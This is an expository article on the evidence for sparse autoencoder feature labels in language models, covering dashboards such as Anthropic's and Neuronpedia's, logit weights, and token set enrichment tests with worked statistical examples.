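# Feature dashboards and statistical enrichment tests as evidence for what sparse autoencoder features mean

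## What a feature label claims and what could support it

A large language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. The individual numbers, called neurons, seldom have a single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which a network has more things to represent than neurons and so represents each one as a direction, a particular combination of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to recover such directions. Each unit in its hidden layer is a feature, and researchers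 usually give a feature a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "past-tense verbs". They commonly support the label either by looking through a page of examples on which the feature responds or by testing statistically whether a set of items, chosen beforehand, is concentrated near the top of a ranking that the feature produces.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The SAE takes in the activations at one token, a vector $x$, and does two things with it. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is active:

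$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a table of weights with one row per feature, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A feature "fires" when its result is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the features that fired:

$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature's direction $d_i$ is a unit vector in the model's activation space. The SAE rewrites $x$ as a sum of these directions, weighted by the feature activations.

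There are far more directions than there are numbers in $x$. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the SAE they studied most closely, and into 131,072 in the largest. Many different sums of these directions would therefore reproduce the same $x$, and only the requirement of sparsity, that few features be active at once, narrows the choice. In the basic form that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction, plus a constant times the sum of the feature activations. A larger constant means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Later designs enforce sparsity more directly. TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs set activations below a learned threshold to zero.

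This procedure trains the SAE without reference to meaning. It uses no list of concepts, and the standard version doesn't use the model's output either. People or another language model label the features afterwards.

### Logit weights

At its final step a language model multiplies its last activation vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. The same multiplication works on a feature's direction:

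$$\ell_i = d_i W_U$$

The entries of $\ell_i$ are the feature's logit weights. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the feature's direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the columns for "walked" and "table" were (1, 2) and (−1, 0.5). The logit weight for "walked" would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the weight for "table" would be 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2. When the feature fired with strength 3, it would add 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 to the score of "walked".

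Real models rescale the last vector before the unembedding, so *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applies that rescaling to the direction first. Bricken and colleagues also had to multiply by the layer's output weights, because their SAE sat inside a layer. Only differences between logit weights matter, since adding one constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

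The calculation needs no text, so it takes very little compute, but it covers only the direct route from the feature to the output. Later layers also take the direction as input and may turn it into something else. Bloom and Lin (2024) warn in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* against treating the direct contribution as the whole effect.

### Four claims in one label

Take an invented feature that somebody has labelled "past-tense verbs". A reader could understand any of four things by it:

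1. The feature fires when a past-tense verb is present.
2. It fires only then.
3. It pushes the model's output towards past-tense verbs.
4. The model learned the distinction in training and uses this feature when it computes its output.

Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires, and specificity is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present. Suppose a text contains 4,000 past-tense verbs, and a feature labeled "past-tense verbs" fires on 1,000 tokens, 800 of which are past-tense verbs. Its specificity is 80% and its sensitivity is 20%. A feature that fires on every verb in any tense has perfect sensitivity for this label but poor specificity. One that fires only on "was" and "had" has perfect specificity but misses most past-tense verbs.

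Either number alone can endorse a wrong label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show it with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their imaginary neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". The label "animal" scores a perfect specificity, because every picture that sets off the neuron does contain an animal. The label "dog" scores a perfect sensitivity, because every dog sets it off. Broad labels do well on specificity and narrow ones on sensitivity, and it takes a measure that combines the two to pick out "pet". (The vocabulary is a trap here. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the neuron, and so they call specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision". Writers who treat the feature as a detector of the concept use the two words the other way round.)

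A feature's effect on what the model writes is separate from when it fires, because in the two equations the encoder's row of weights determines the firing and the decoder's direction determines what the feature adds. Liu and Deng describe the encoder as reading from the model and the decoder as writing into it, and either side can be interpretable without the other. The invented feature might fire on "walked" and "ate" without error and raise the scores of "into" and "away", which would make sense because English seldom puts two past-tense verbs in a row. Or it might fire on the "she" of a story and promote "walked", in which case the label would describe the output well but be wrong about when the feature fires.

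Some real features respond to one thing and make the model write another. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of two of Google's open Gemma-2 models. For each feature they took the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. An input score gave the share of the feature's strongest-firing tokens that were among those 20. An output score measured how likely the model became to produce one of the 20 when the researchers forced the feature to a high activation. Few features scored high on both. In the early layers the input scores were high and the output scores close to zero, and in the late layers it was the reverse. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", and the tokens with its highest logit weights are all spellings of "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeatedly wrote "school",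 as if "primary" had been the previous word. The logit weights were therefore a good guide to what the feature detects but a bad guide to what it makes the model write, presumably because many layers lay between the feature and the output. A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.808 for "hair" and an input score of zero. Something recognisable may still set it off, but not one of the tokens it promotes.

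Sometimes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes combine into a meaning that neither has alone. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They also compared descriptions written from activating examples with descriptions written from promoted tokens. Descriptions from activating examples were generally better for predicting which texts activate a feature, but worse for identifying text the model wrote under the feature's influence. Descriptions that used both activating examples and promoted tokens did best overall.

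The remaining claim is that the model uses the feature. Bricken and colleagues concede that, because an SAE trains on activations, its features could in principle reflect structure in the training data that is irrelevant to what the network does. The invented past-tense feature could arise this way. "Walked" and "jumped" are different tokens from "table" before the model processes them, and an SAE trained to describe whatever vectors it receives using few features at a time might well give frequent groups of tokens a feature of their own. That feature would fire on past-tense verbs, and its direction might even line up with past-tense verbs in the unembedding, although no later part of the model depended on it. Bricken and colleagues also note that logit weights can overstate a feature's role, because its activations may be too small to matter or because it may fire only where other features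 have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by ablating it, which means removing the feature's contribution during a forward pass and measuring how the output changes. Liu and Deng did this for features whose logit weights favoured a coherent group of tokens. Removing one of these features changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size that fired at the same position. This is good evidence that logit weights can predict a real effect, but each test used only the prompt on which the feature fired most strongly, and the effect at typical activation levels could be much smaller.

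A model can also use a feature for which the output claim fails. Liu and Deng found features whose removal strongly changed the next layer's attention pattern, and a feature can have that effect without aligning with any recognisable token. By their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models had outputs that aligned with a coherent group of tokens. They chose to set the cut-offs at the median of one layer, so the figure isn't a definitive count, but it is reason enough not to expect every feature to have an output that a word can describe.

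### Two kinds of evidence

A feature dashboard is a page that shows the passages on which one feature fires most strongly (its top-activating examples), a histogram of its activations, and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The public website Neuronpedia hosts such pages for hundreds of thousands of features. A person or a language model reads the page and proposes a label or judges an existing one. The great advantage is that nobody has to know in advance what to look for. The top-activating examples bear mainly on specificity, and only at the top of the feature's range. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, someone who judges only strongly activating inputs measures how often the concept is present when the unit is active. If a feature is labeled "past-tense verbs", the past-tense verbs it doesn't fire on can't appear among its strongest examples.

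An enrichment test instead begins with a hypothesis. The researcher chooses a set, such as all past-tense verbs in the vocabulary, takes a ranking of the vocabulary, and computes whether members of the set appear near the top more often than chance would predict. The method comes from genetics, where biologists have long used it to test whether the genes in a known pathway are unusually active in, for instance, diseased tissue. Bloom and Lin applied it to SAE features, using a running sum down the ranking as the test statistic. The test gives a number and can be run on thousands of features with little compute, but it can only find sets that someone thought to include.

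What such a test supports depends on the ranking. Bloom and Lin ranked the vocabulary by one feature's logit weights, so a concentration of past-tense verbs at the top is evidence about what the feature promotes, but not about when it fires. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied models of cells, whose inputs are genes instead of words. Kendiukhov ranked the genes by how strongly each one activated a feature on average, then checked the top 20 for overlap with gene sets from five databases. Enrichment in this ranking is evidence about when the feature fires, and Kendiukhov states that such annotation establishes correlation, not causation.

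We can also hold the set fixed and rank the features by how well each scores on it, as Bloom and Lin did when they plotted thousands of features against one set to look for outliers. This can identify, for example, which feature in an SAE most promotes past-tense verbs. The top-ranked feature may still match the label poorly, since some feature has to rank first. Bloom and Lin also suggested replacing the tokens in the test with features, since the method needs only a ranking and a set, but nobody yet knew which groups of features were meaningful.

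### What a p-value is a p-value of

Claiming that a set is over-represented requires a null hypothesis, a description of the results to expect if nothing is there. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the label is wrong.

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, of which 2,500, or 5%, are past-tense verbs. Under the null hypothesis that a feature's 20 most promoted tokens are a random draw from the vocabulary, we would expect one of them to be a past-tense verb. Suppose a researcher finds five. The chance of five or more in a random draw is about 0.0026, which looks convincing for a single feature.

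Now the researcher runs the same test on 5,000 features. Even if every feature had a random list, about 13 would reach five past-tense verbs by luck. If 130 features reach it, up to 13 of them, or 10%, are probably flukes. The expected share of false positives among reported positives is called the false discovery rate (FDR). Kendiukhov tested thousands of features against many gene sets and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, to keep the FDR below 5%.

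Controlling the false discovery rate guards against chance results, but not against a null hypothesis that is too easy to reject. In the example, 15 of the 20 promoted tokens are not past-tense verbs, and a feature that promoted verbs in general, or any word ending in "-ed", could produce the same count. Bloom and Lin found a similar ambiguity in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, where one feature appeared to promote both past-tense verbs and past participles. Many verbs have the same spelling in both forms, so one can't really tell the two sets apart out of context. Comparing the feature with a random draw of tokens is also a problem because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar columns in the unembedding matrix. A direction that favours "walked" will tend to favour "talked" and "jumped" as well, whatever the reason it favours "walked". Even a random direction could then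 have related words at the top of its ranking more often than a random draw of tokens would. Comparing the feature with random directions is therefore a stricter test, and the same five verbs could fail it after passing the comparison with random tokens.

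## The feature dashboard, from Anthropic's Arabic-script feature to Neuronpedia

The dashboards on Neuronpedia follow a design that Bricken and colleagues published with their 2023 study of a one-layer model trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The first feature they analysed in detail, number 3450 in their main SAE, is labelled "Arabic script" and fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share the script. Bricken and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked it. They chose this feature, and others for Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits), because a short program can recognise each concept, which let them check the labels against something other than their own reading. For most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, such a program is hard to write.

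### The panels and their examples

Bricken and colleagues filled the dashboards by running 100 million tokens of training data through the model and the SAE, using only 10 tokens from any one passage. Each example shows one of these tokens with four more on either side. An orange background marks the tokens on which the feature fires, and underlines mark the tokens whose probability changes when the researchers ablate the feature. The dashboard also shows the feature's activation histogram and logit weights.

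Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the feature's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each one. They had noticed that many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest examples, but turn out to have several when one looks at weaker ones too.

A page sampled this way lets readers see at what strength the label starts to fail, but they shouldn't estimate specificity by counting its examples. Features typically fire weakly far more often than strongly, so showing equally many examples from each interval underrepresents weak firings. Suppose that 60% of a feature's firings fall in the lowest of eleven intervals, where the label fits 30% of them, and that it fits 95% of the firings in each of the other ten. The feature's specificity is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 95% = 56%, but the label would fit (30% + 10 × 95%) / 11 = 89% of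 the examples on the page.

The model represents many Arabic characters with two tokens because its vocabulary has no single token for them. The examples for the Arabic-script feature show that it typically fires only on the second token of these characters, a detail its label doesn't include.

The logit weights fit this behaviour. Most of the vocabulary lies in a large hump around zero, with a much smaller hump far to the right. The small hump contains Arabic characters and tokens that form the first half of one, as one would expect after a complete Arabic character.

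The hump around zero probably means very little. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start and found a matching Arabic-script feature in it. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features strongly promoted the Arabic tokens, while the weights of all other tokens were close to unrelated noise. The researchers attributed this noise to interference, a by-product of packing many directions into few neurons. The gap was larger for a pair of features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS One* in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated, because the full stop that follows "pone" was the only token with a high weight in both models. A list of promoted tokens is therefore informative only for tokens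 whose weights are clearly higher than those of the rest of the vocabulary.

### Checking the label against a program

The program that recognises Arabic script gives every token a score. It takes a string $s$ that ends in the token and computes how much more likely the string is in Arabic-script text than in the dataset as a whole:

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

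The right-hand side follows from Bayes' rule and is easy to calculate. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate blocks for Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if all characters of the string belong to these blocks and to $10^{-10}$ if any does not. With $P(\text{Arabic})$ at 0.0013, the score is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second, so it is effectively binary. For a token that is only part of a character, they set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to the fraction of its randomly sampled occurrences that were in Arabic script. They computed the score for strings of several lengths and kept the highest.

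By this measure, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That 81% is the feature's specificity, about 620 times what random firing would give. Specificity rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. Someone who saw only the strong examples would think the label almost perfect, although about one firing in five falls on something else. Some of these may be misclassified, because the program counts punctuation inside Arabic text as non-Arabic. Even the 25% for the weakest firings is nearly 200 times the base rate.

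Bricken and colleagues argue that the weak firings also matter less. When they weighted each firing by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic script. This is a good argument for a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation. They concede that it rests on heuristics for deeper models.

The label does worse on sensitivity. In a random sample of text, the feature failed to fire on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic definite article. Another Arabic-script feature fired on exactly those five, and a third fires on the first token of characters that the vocabulary splits into two tokens. "Arabic script" is a fair description of what the feature responds to, but someone using this feature alone to find Arabic in a text would miss a good deal of it. Bricken and colleagues don't report sensitivity as a percentage, but they do report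 a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the program's output over 40 million tokens, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity.

The same correlation was 0.80 for the DNA feature, 0.55 for the Hebrew feature and 0.38 for the base64 feature. Ranking the labels by these numbers would be a mistake, because the numbers also depend on how well each program identifies its category. The DNA program accepted only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it rejected "TGG AGT", which contains a space. When Bricken and colleagues read a sample of cases in which program and feature disagreed, the feature was right about the DNA in all but two. They attribute the low figure for base64 mostly to a program that was too broad, because it also accepted hexadecimal numbers, for which the SAE has a separate feature. Both problems were found by looking at individual examples.

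To test how the Arabic-script feature affects the model's output, Bricken and colleagues ablated it throughout a passage. In one passage where it had fired on every token, ablation made all the Arabic tokens less likely and the full stop more likely. The feature also helped the model predict Arabic script when it was about half as active, but by a smaller amount. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. They then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue with more numbers, and held the feature at its highest observed activation while the model wrote. They report that the resulting text matched the feature's label. These results are direct evidence that the model uses the feature, but they come from individual passages, not an average over many.

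### A blinded rating of 162 features and neurons

Four hand-picked features show that an SAE can find a feature with a clear meaning. To find out whether the typical feature has one, Adam Jermyn, a co-author of Bricken et al., rated features and neurons blind. He formed an interpretation from the examples and the promoted tokens, then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in it, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, up to 3 for how well the promoted tokens did, and up to 3 for how narrow it was. If some promoted tokens didn't fit, he could add one point for a clear gap in weight between those and the tokens that did. A feature whose promoted tokens all fit can't get this point, so the maximum is 14.

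Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Stronger intervals fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones.

The difference between 0 and 12 is enormous, and I would not expect a second rater to reverse it.

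The absolute score is less reliable. The sample left out 168 features that never fired and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million, together 11% of the SAE. Neurons fire on a much larger share of tokens than features do, so the rater may often have been able to guess which he was looking at. He also judged each interpretation against the same dashboard he had used to form it. A high score therefore means that the dashboard makes sense to a careful reader. It doesn't show whether the interpretation predicts the feature's behaviour on new text, which automated explanation scores try to measure.

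### How Neuronpedia makes a page

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a site where volunteers proposed explanations of single neurons, partly as a game. When Joseph Bloom released SAEs for GPT-2 small, Lin generated activation data for more than 3,000 features in each of the model's 12 layers and put them on the site. Lin and Bloom then rebuilt the site around SAEs. They could use an open-source copy of Anthropic's dashboard written by the programmer Callum McDougall. *SAEDashboard*, an extension of McDougall's program, now produces such pages in large numbers.

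As of 2026, Neuronpedia offers more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data, and a search over 50 million features and other vectors. It covers models from GPT-2 small to recent open models such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It hosts SAEs from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and other organisations, and its funders include Anthropic.

A feature's page is built from a fixed sample of text. For many SAEs the sample is 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, and for one SAE on Neuronpedia trained on Gemma 2 it is 36,864 passages, or 4.7 million tokens. Both are much smaller than the 100 million tokens that Bricken and colleagues used. One feature on Neuronpedia that promotes "Dashboard" and its variants has an activation density of 0.003%, or roughly 90 firings in 3.1 million tokens. With so few firings, a rare second meaning could easily be missing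 from the page. The source of the text also varies. The GPT-2 pages, for instance, use web text, while the Gemma pages use the Pile, which contains a lot of scientific writing.

A language model usually writes the label at the top. According to Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features*, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a description from the top activations. Users can vote on a label or add their own, and a language model also gives some labels a score of up to 100. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes a newer method, which gives the labelling model the token at each maximum activation, 24 tokens around it, and the ten tokens the feature promotes most.

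Such labels can differ a lot for the same feature. For one feature in Gemma 2, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The example shown with both labels is a sentence about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". The first label is a piece of a word and the second is the subject of the text, and we can't tell from a single passage which the feature responds to. Another label, by OpenAI's o3, still contains part of the model's working notes on the promoted tokens.

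Agreement between labels can also be weaker evidence than it seems. On Neuronpedia, one OpenAI model labelled a GPT-2 small feature "words related to the Arabic language" and another labelled it "references to the Arabic language". Both models used the same labelling method, so they would share any error that comes from the choice of examples. The configuration on the page is more helpful here, because it shows that the SAE takes its input before the model's first layer, where a token's vector contains only the token's identity and position. The feature can therefore respond to particular tokens, perhaps "Arabic" itself, but not to a reference that spans several words.

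The panels of one page can also support different interpretations of a feature. A feature from the last layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the label "various forms of the Arabic script" on Neuronpedia, yet its most promoted tokens are variants of "Title". Its logit weights range only from −0.08 to 0.10, so the promoted tokens differ little from the suppressed ones. On the page for the "Dashboard" feature, the weights range from −0.36 to 2.17. The Arabic label may still correctly describe when the Llama feature fires, but the token list doesn't support it as a description of what the feature promotes.

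### Testing, searching and steering

Lin and Bloom let users test features on their own text because, they warned, top-activating examples can mislead. They consider such tests crucial for checking whether a researcher has understood a feature. The user types a passage, Neuronpedia runs it through the model and the SAE, and the page shows how strongly the feature fires on each token.

This lets a user choose passages on which competing labels make different predictions. If all the stored examples for a feature are in Arabic, the labels "Arabic script", "the Arabic language" and "the Middle East" would all fit them. A sentence in Farsi, which is written in Arabic script, tests the script without the language. Arabic in Latin letters tests the language without the script, and an English news report from Cairo tests the region without either. A user can also look for misses, such as the gap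 at "al-", which would show up in almost any Arabic paragraph. A handful of such tests can refute a label, but they can't measure the feature's specificity or sensitivity, because the user picked the passages and they may not resemble ordinary text.

Neuronpedia users can search for features in two ways. They can search the labels by meaning, which is quick but unreliable when the labels are wrong. A search for Arabic script could well return the Llama feature, and it would miss an Arabic feature with a bad label. Users can also enter a text and find the features that respond to it most strongly. This search doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the better way to find out whether several features share a concept, as they did in Bricken and colleagues' model.

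Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activations as the model generates text, at a strength the user sets. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they held the Arabic-script feature at its maximum. Steering gives evidence about how the feature affects the model's output, but not about when the feature fires.

### The case for inspection, and a reply

The best argument for inspection is still that it needs no list of concepts. For example, Bricken and colleagues found three base64 features where a smaller SAE had only one. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits, but the third, A/1/1544, seemed to follow no rule. Then they noticed that it responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded the strings in its top examples and found stretches of readable text, whereas the top examples of the other two features contained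 none. The feature apparently responds to base64 that encodes text, a concept hardly anyone would have listed for an enrichment test.

*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note that Anthropic published in March 2024, turns this into a general defence. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who both also worked on the Arabic-script study, argue that statistics are good for deciding between a few known hypotheses, but that interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. They compare the situation to that of a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy, who couldn't have thought of nuclear physics. They also distrust papers that define a metric and measure it very carefully without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. They had made this mistake themselves when Anthropic tried a different penalty for training SAEs. The summary statistics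 looked promising, and the team discovered that they were misleading only after looking at the features.

Olah and Jermyn also hold that some observations need no statistics. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the pattern was too complex to be noise or a flaw in the lens, and it would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first. They call this the "signal of structure". The Arabic-script feature is a fair example. If a reader draws 20 of its firings at random and finds Arabic script in 16, the reader can see without a calculation that the feature isn't firing on random tokens. If it were, the chance of exactly that result would be about $3 \times 10^{-43}$.

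But the calculation and the glance reject the same weak null hypothesis, and neither shows whether the feature represents Arabic script or the Arabic language. Olah and Jermyn similarly say of one of their examples, a pattern of weights in an image model, that its interpretation is debatable but something is clearly there. They admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, and add that the structure must not come from another source. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image, for example, produce striking pictures that mostly reflect the image itself. Dashboards are open to the same doubt, because text is full of structure before any model processes it.

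Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford University, objected to this position in 2026. He has some sympathy for it and agrees that benchmarks can tempt researchers into polishing old ideas, but he worries that new ideas have an even harder time without them. An unknown group with an odd method will get attention if the method does well on a shared test. Without such tests, attention follows fashion, and prominent groups get it whatever they do. Potts began his career in theoretical linguistics, where he saw Noam Chomsky's Minimalism remain a "program" for more than 30 years without becoming a theory. He has a stake in the debate as a co-author of AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple alternatives at steering. He points out that his group built it in a few months with little money, so a company like Anthropic could easily afford both free exploration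 and fair comparisons.

Potts also doubts that SAEs discover concepts as freely as their supporters say. Researchers expect an SAE to find certain concepts, and if it doesn't, they change the settings and train again, so their expectations shape the features they end up with. An SAE also has a fixed number of features, and when none of them matches a concept, researchers can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE missed it.

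This is a strong objection to using inspection to compare methods, but a weaker one to using it to generate hypotheses. No benchmark would have led researchers to look for base64 that encodes text. Hooke's example, however, only justifies inspection as evidence that something exists. One convincing dashboard is enough to show that an SAE can isolate Arabic script, no matter how many others the researchers passed over to find it. It can't show how often SAE features have a clear meaning, or that SAEs find such features better than another method would. For those questions, how the researchers chose their examples matters a great deal.

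## Token set enrichment analysis in GPT-2 small: how the test works

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, which Joseph Bloom posted on 11 March 2024, introduced token set enrichment analysis (TSEA), a way to check thousands of features against a list of tokens, such as digits, capitalised words or past-tense verbs. These lists are easy to write, and checking features against them takes little effort. But a researcher has to think of each hypothesis first, and nobody would have listed base64 that encodes text. Bloom and Lin tried TSEA on an SAE with 24,576 features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They took the method from genetics, where statisticians had already argued for years about what its p-values mean.

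### From gene sets to token sets

Biologists developed the method for experiments in which they measure the activity of thousands of genes in two groups of samples, such as tumours that respond to a drug and tumours that don't. They rank the genes by how much their activity differs between the groups and then read the top of the list, much as one reads the promoted tokens on a dashboard. *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo et al., 2005) describes the problems with this approach. Sometimes no single gene stands out from the noise, or hundreds do but with no visible theme. In that case the interpretation depends on which biologist reads the list. Small changes spread over many genes can also escape notice. In muscle tissue from diabetics, for example, the genes for oxidative phosphorylation (a process by which cells obtain energy) were on average only 20% less active than in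 healthy people. A test that counted how many of these genes were among the most changed gave a p-value of 0.08. Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), which uses the whole ranking, gave 0.008.

Sets can also be more reproducible than single items. When Subramanian and colleagues compared two studies of lung cancer, only 12 of the 100 genes most strongly linked to a poor outcome in one study were also in the other study's top 100. But five of the eight gene sets enriched in the first study were identical or related to sets enriched in the second. The same may be true of features. The matching Arabic-script features in Bricken and colleagues' two models had similar logit weights only for the Arabic tokens, so a test on the set of Arabic tokens would probably have given the same result for both.

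Subramanian and colleagues started with a catalogue of 1,325 gene sets, many from databases biologists had curated by hand. Bloom and Lin had no such catalogue for tokens, so they made their own sets in three ways. They used text patterns to collect the tokens that start with a space (33,135), start with a capital letter (16,777), consist only of capitals (2,775), consist only of digits (1,691) or are punctuation (529). They used NLTK, a language-processing toolkit, to make four sets of verb forms: 2,007 past participles, 1,873 forms in "-ing", 413 base forms and 216 past-tense forms. Finally, they took the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls.

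The test assumes that the token sets are meaningful, but some of them are rough. NLTK's tagger is designed to tag words in a sentence, not isolated tokens. It classed "pledged" as a past participle and "remained" as a past-tense verb, although each word can be either. A set defined by a text pattern can also leave out tokens that its name suggests it includes. *SAE tutorial* (2024), by the Korean-language blogger 이게될까, reproduces the notebook that Bloom and Lin's software library offers for repeating their analysis. The notebook's pattern for punctuation excludes any token that contains a letter. GPT-2's vocabulary writes a leading space as "Ġ", which Python treats as a letter, so the pattern would leave out a closing bracket with a space before it, which is the example Bloom and Lin give for this set. They may have used a different pattern at the time.

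### The running sum

The calculation needs a ranking and a set. Rank all $N$ tokens of the vocabulary by a feature's logit weights, highest first, and let $S$ be a set of $m$ tokens. Then walk down the list with a running sum that starts at zero. Add $1/m$ at every token in the set and subtract $1/(N-m)$ at every other token. After $i$ tokens the sum is

$$D(i) = \frac{\text{members of } S \text{ among the first } i}{m} - \frac{\text{other tokens among the first } i}{N-m}$$

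The enrichment score is the value of $D(i)$ that lies farthest from zero. A score of 0.6 could mean that, at some point in the ranking, the walk has passed 70% of the set but only 10% of all other tokens. A negative score means that the set is concentrated at the bottom of the ranking, among the tokens that the feature suppresses. The score reaches 1 only if every member of the set ranks above every other token.

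Suppose a vocabulary had ten tokens and the set of past-tense verbs contained three of them, at ranks 1, 2 and 5. Each verb adds 1/3 and each of the remaining seven tokens subtracts 1/7. The last column of the table is for a second version of the score, explained below.

| Rank | Token | In the set | Logit weight | Sum with equal steps | Sum with weighted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walked | yes | 2.0 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
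| 2 | talked | yes | 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.875 |
| 3 | walking | no | 0.9 | 0.524 | 0.732 |
| 4 | into | no | 0.6 | 0.381 | 0.589 |
| 5 | jumped | yes | 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 6 | table | no | 0.2 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| 7 | blue | no | −0.1 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 8 | seven | no | −0.4 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 9 | Paris | no | −0.7 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 10 | ( | no | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal steps, the largest deviation is 0.714, at rank 5. The p-value is the probability of a deviation at least this large if the three verbs were equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Three tokens can occupy ten positions in 120 ways. The sum can't exceed 2/3 before the third verb, so a placement scores 0.714 or more only if all three verbs are in the top five. That happens in 10 placements, so the one-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. If the researcher would have been equally interested in a set concentrated at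 the bottom, another 10 placements count and the p-value doubles to 0.167.

Nobody can list all the placements in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A computer can instead shuffle the tokens many times and record how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. For equal steps and large sets there is also a standard approximation for the one-sided p-value:

$$p \approx \exp\left(-2\,\mathrm{ES}^2\,\frac{m(N-m)}{N}\right)$$

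where ES is the enrichment score.

### Equal or weighted steps

An early version of GSEA used equal steps, and Subramanian and colleagues found a flaw in it. A set can score well because its members cluster in the middle of the ranking. When they compared cell lines from men and women, a set of genes related to certain immune cells had a p-value of 0.023, although it was concentrated neither at the top nor at the bottom. They therefore made the upward steps depend on how strongly each gene differed between the groups. With logit weights $\ell_j$ in place of gene differences, the first fraction becomes

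$$P_{\text{hit}}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \le i,\; j \in S} |\ell_j|^{a}}{\sum_{j \in S} |\ell_j|^{a}}$$

and the downward steps stay as they were. If the exponent $a$ is 0, all upward steps are equal and the score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, an older measure of the difference between two distributions. Subramanian and colleagues set it to 1. The p-value of the immune-cell set rose to 0.54, while a set of genes that really are more active in women went from 0.007 to below 0.001.

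In the ten-token example, weighting gives the three verbs steps of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and the score peaks at 0.875 at rank 2. With the ranking and its weights fixed, only 5 of the 120 possible placements of the set score at least that high, so the p-value is 0.042. The result is significant at the usual 5% level with weighting but not without it, which is a good reason to choose the version before seeing the results. With weighting, the score can also rise when a verb moves down the ranking. If the third verb were at rank 8 instead of rank 5, the score would be 0.897, because that verb's weight would be closer to zero and it would count for less.

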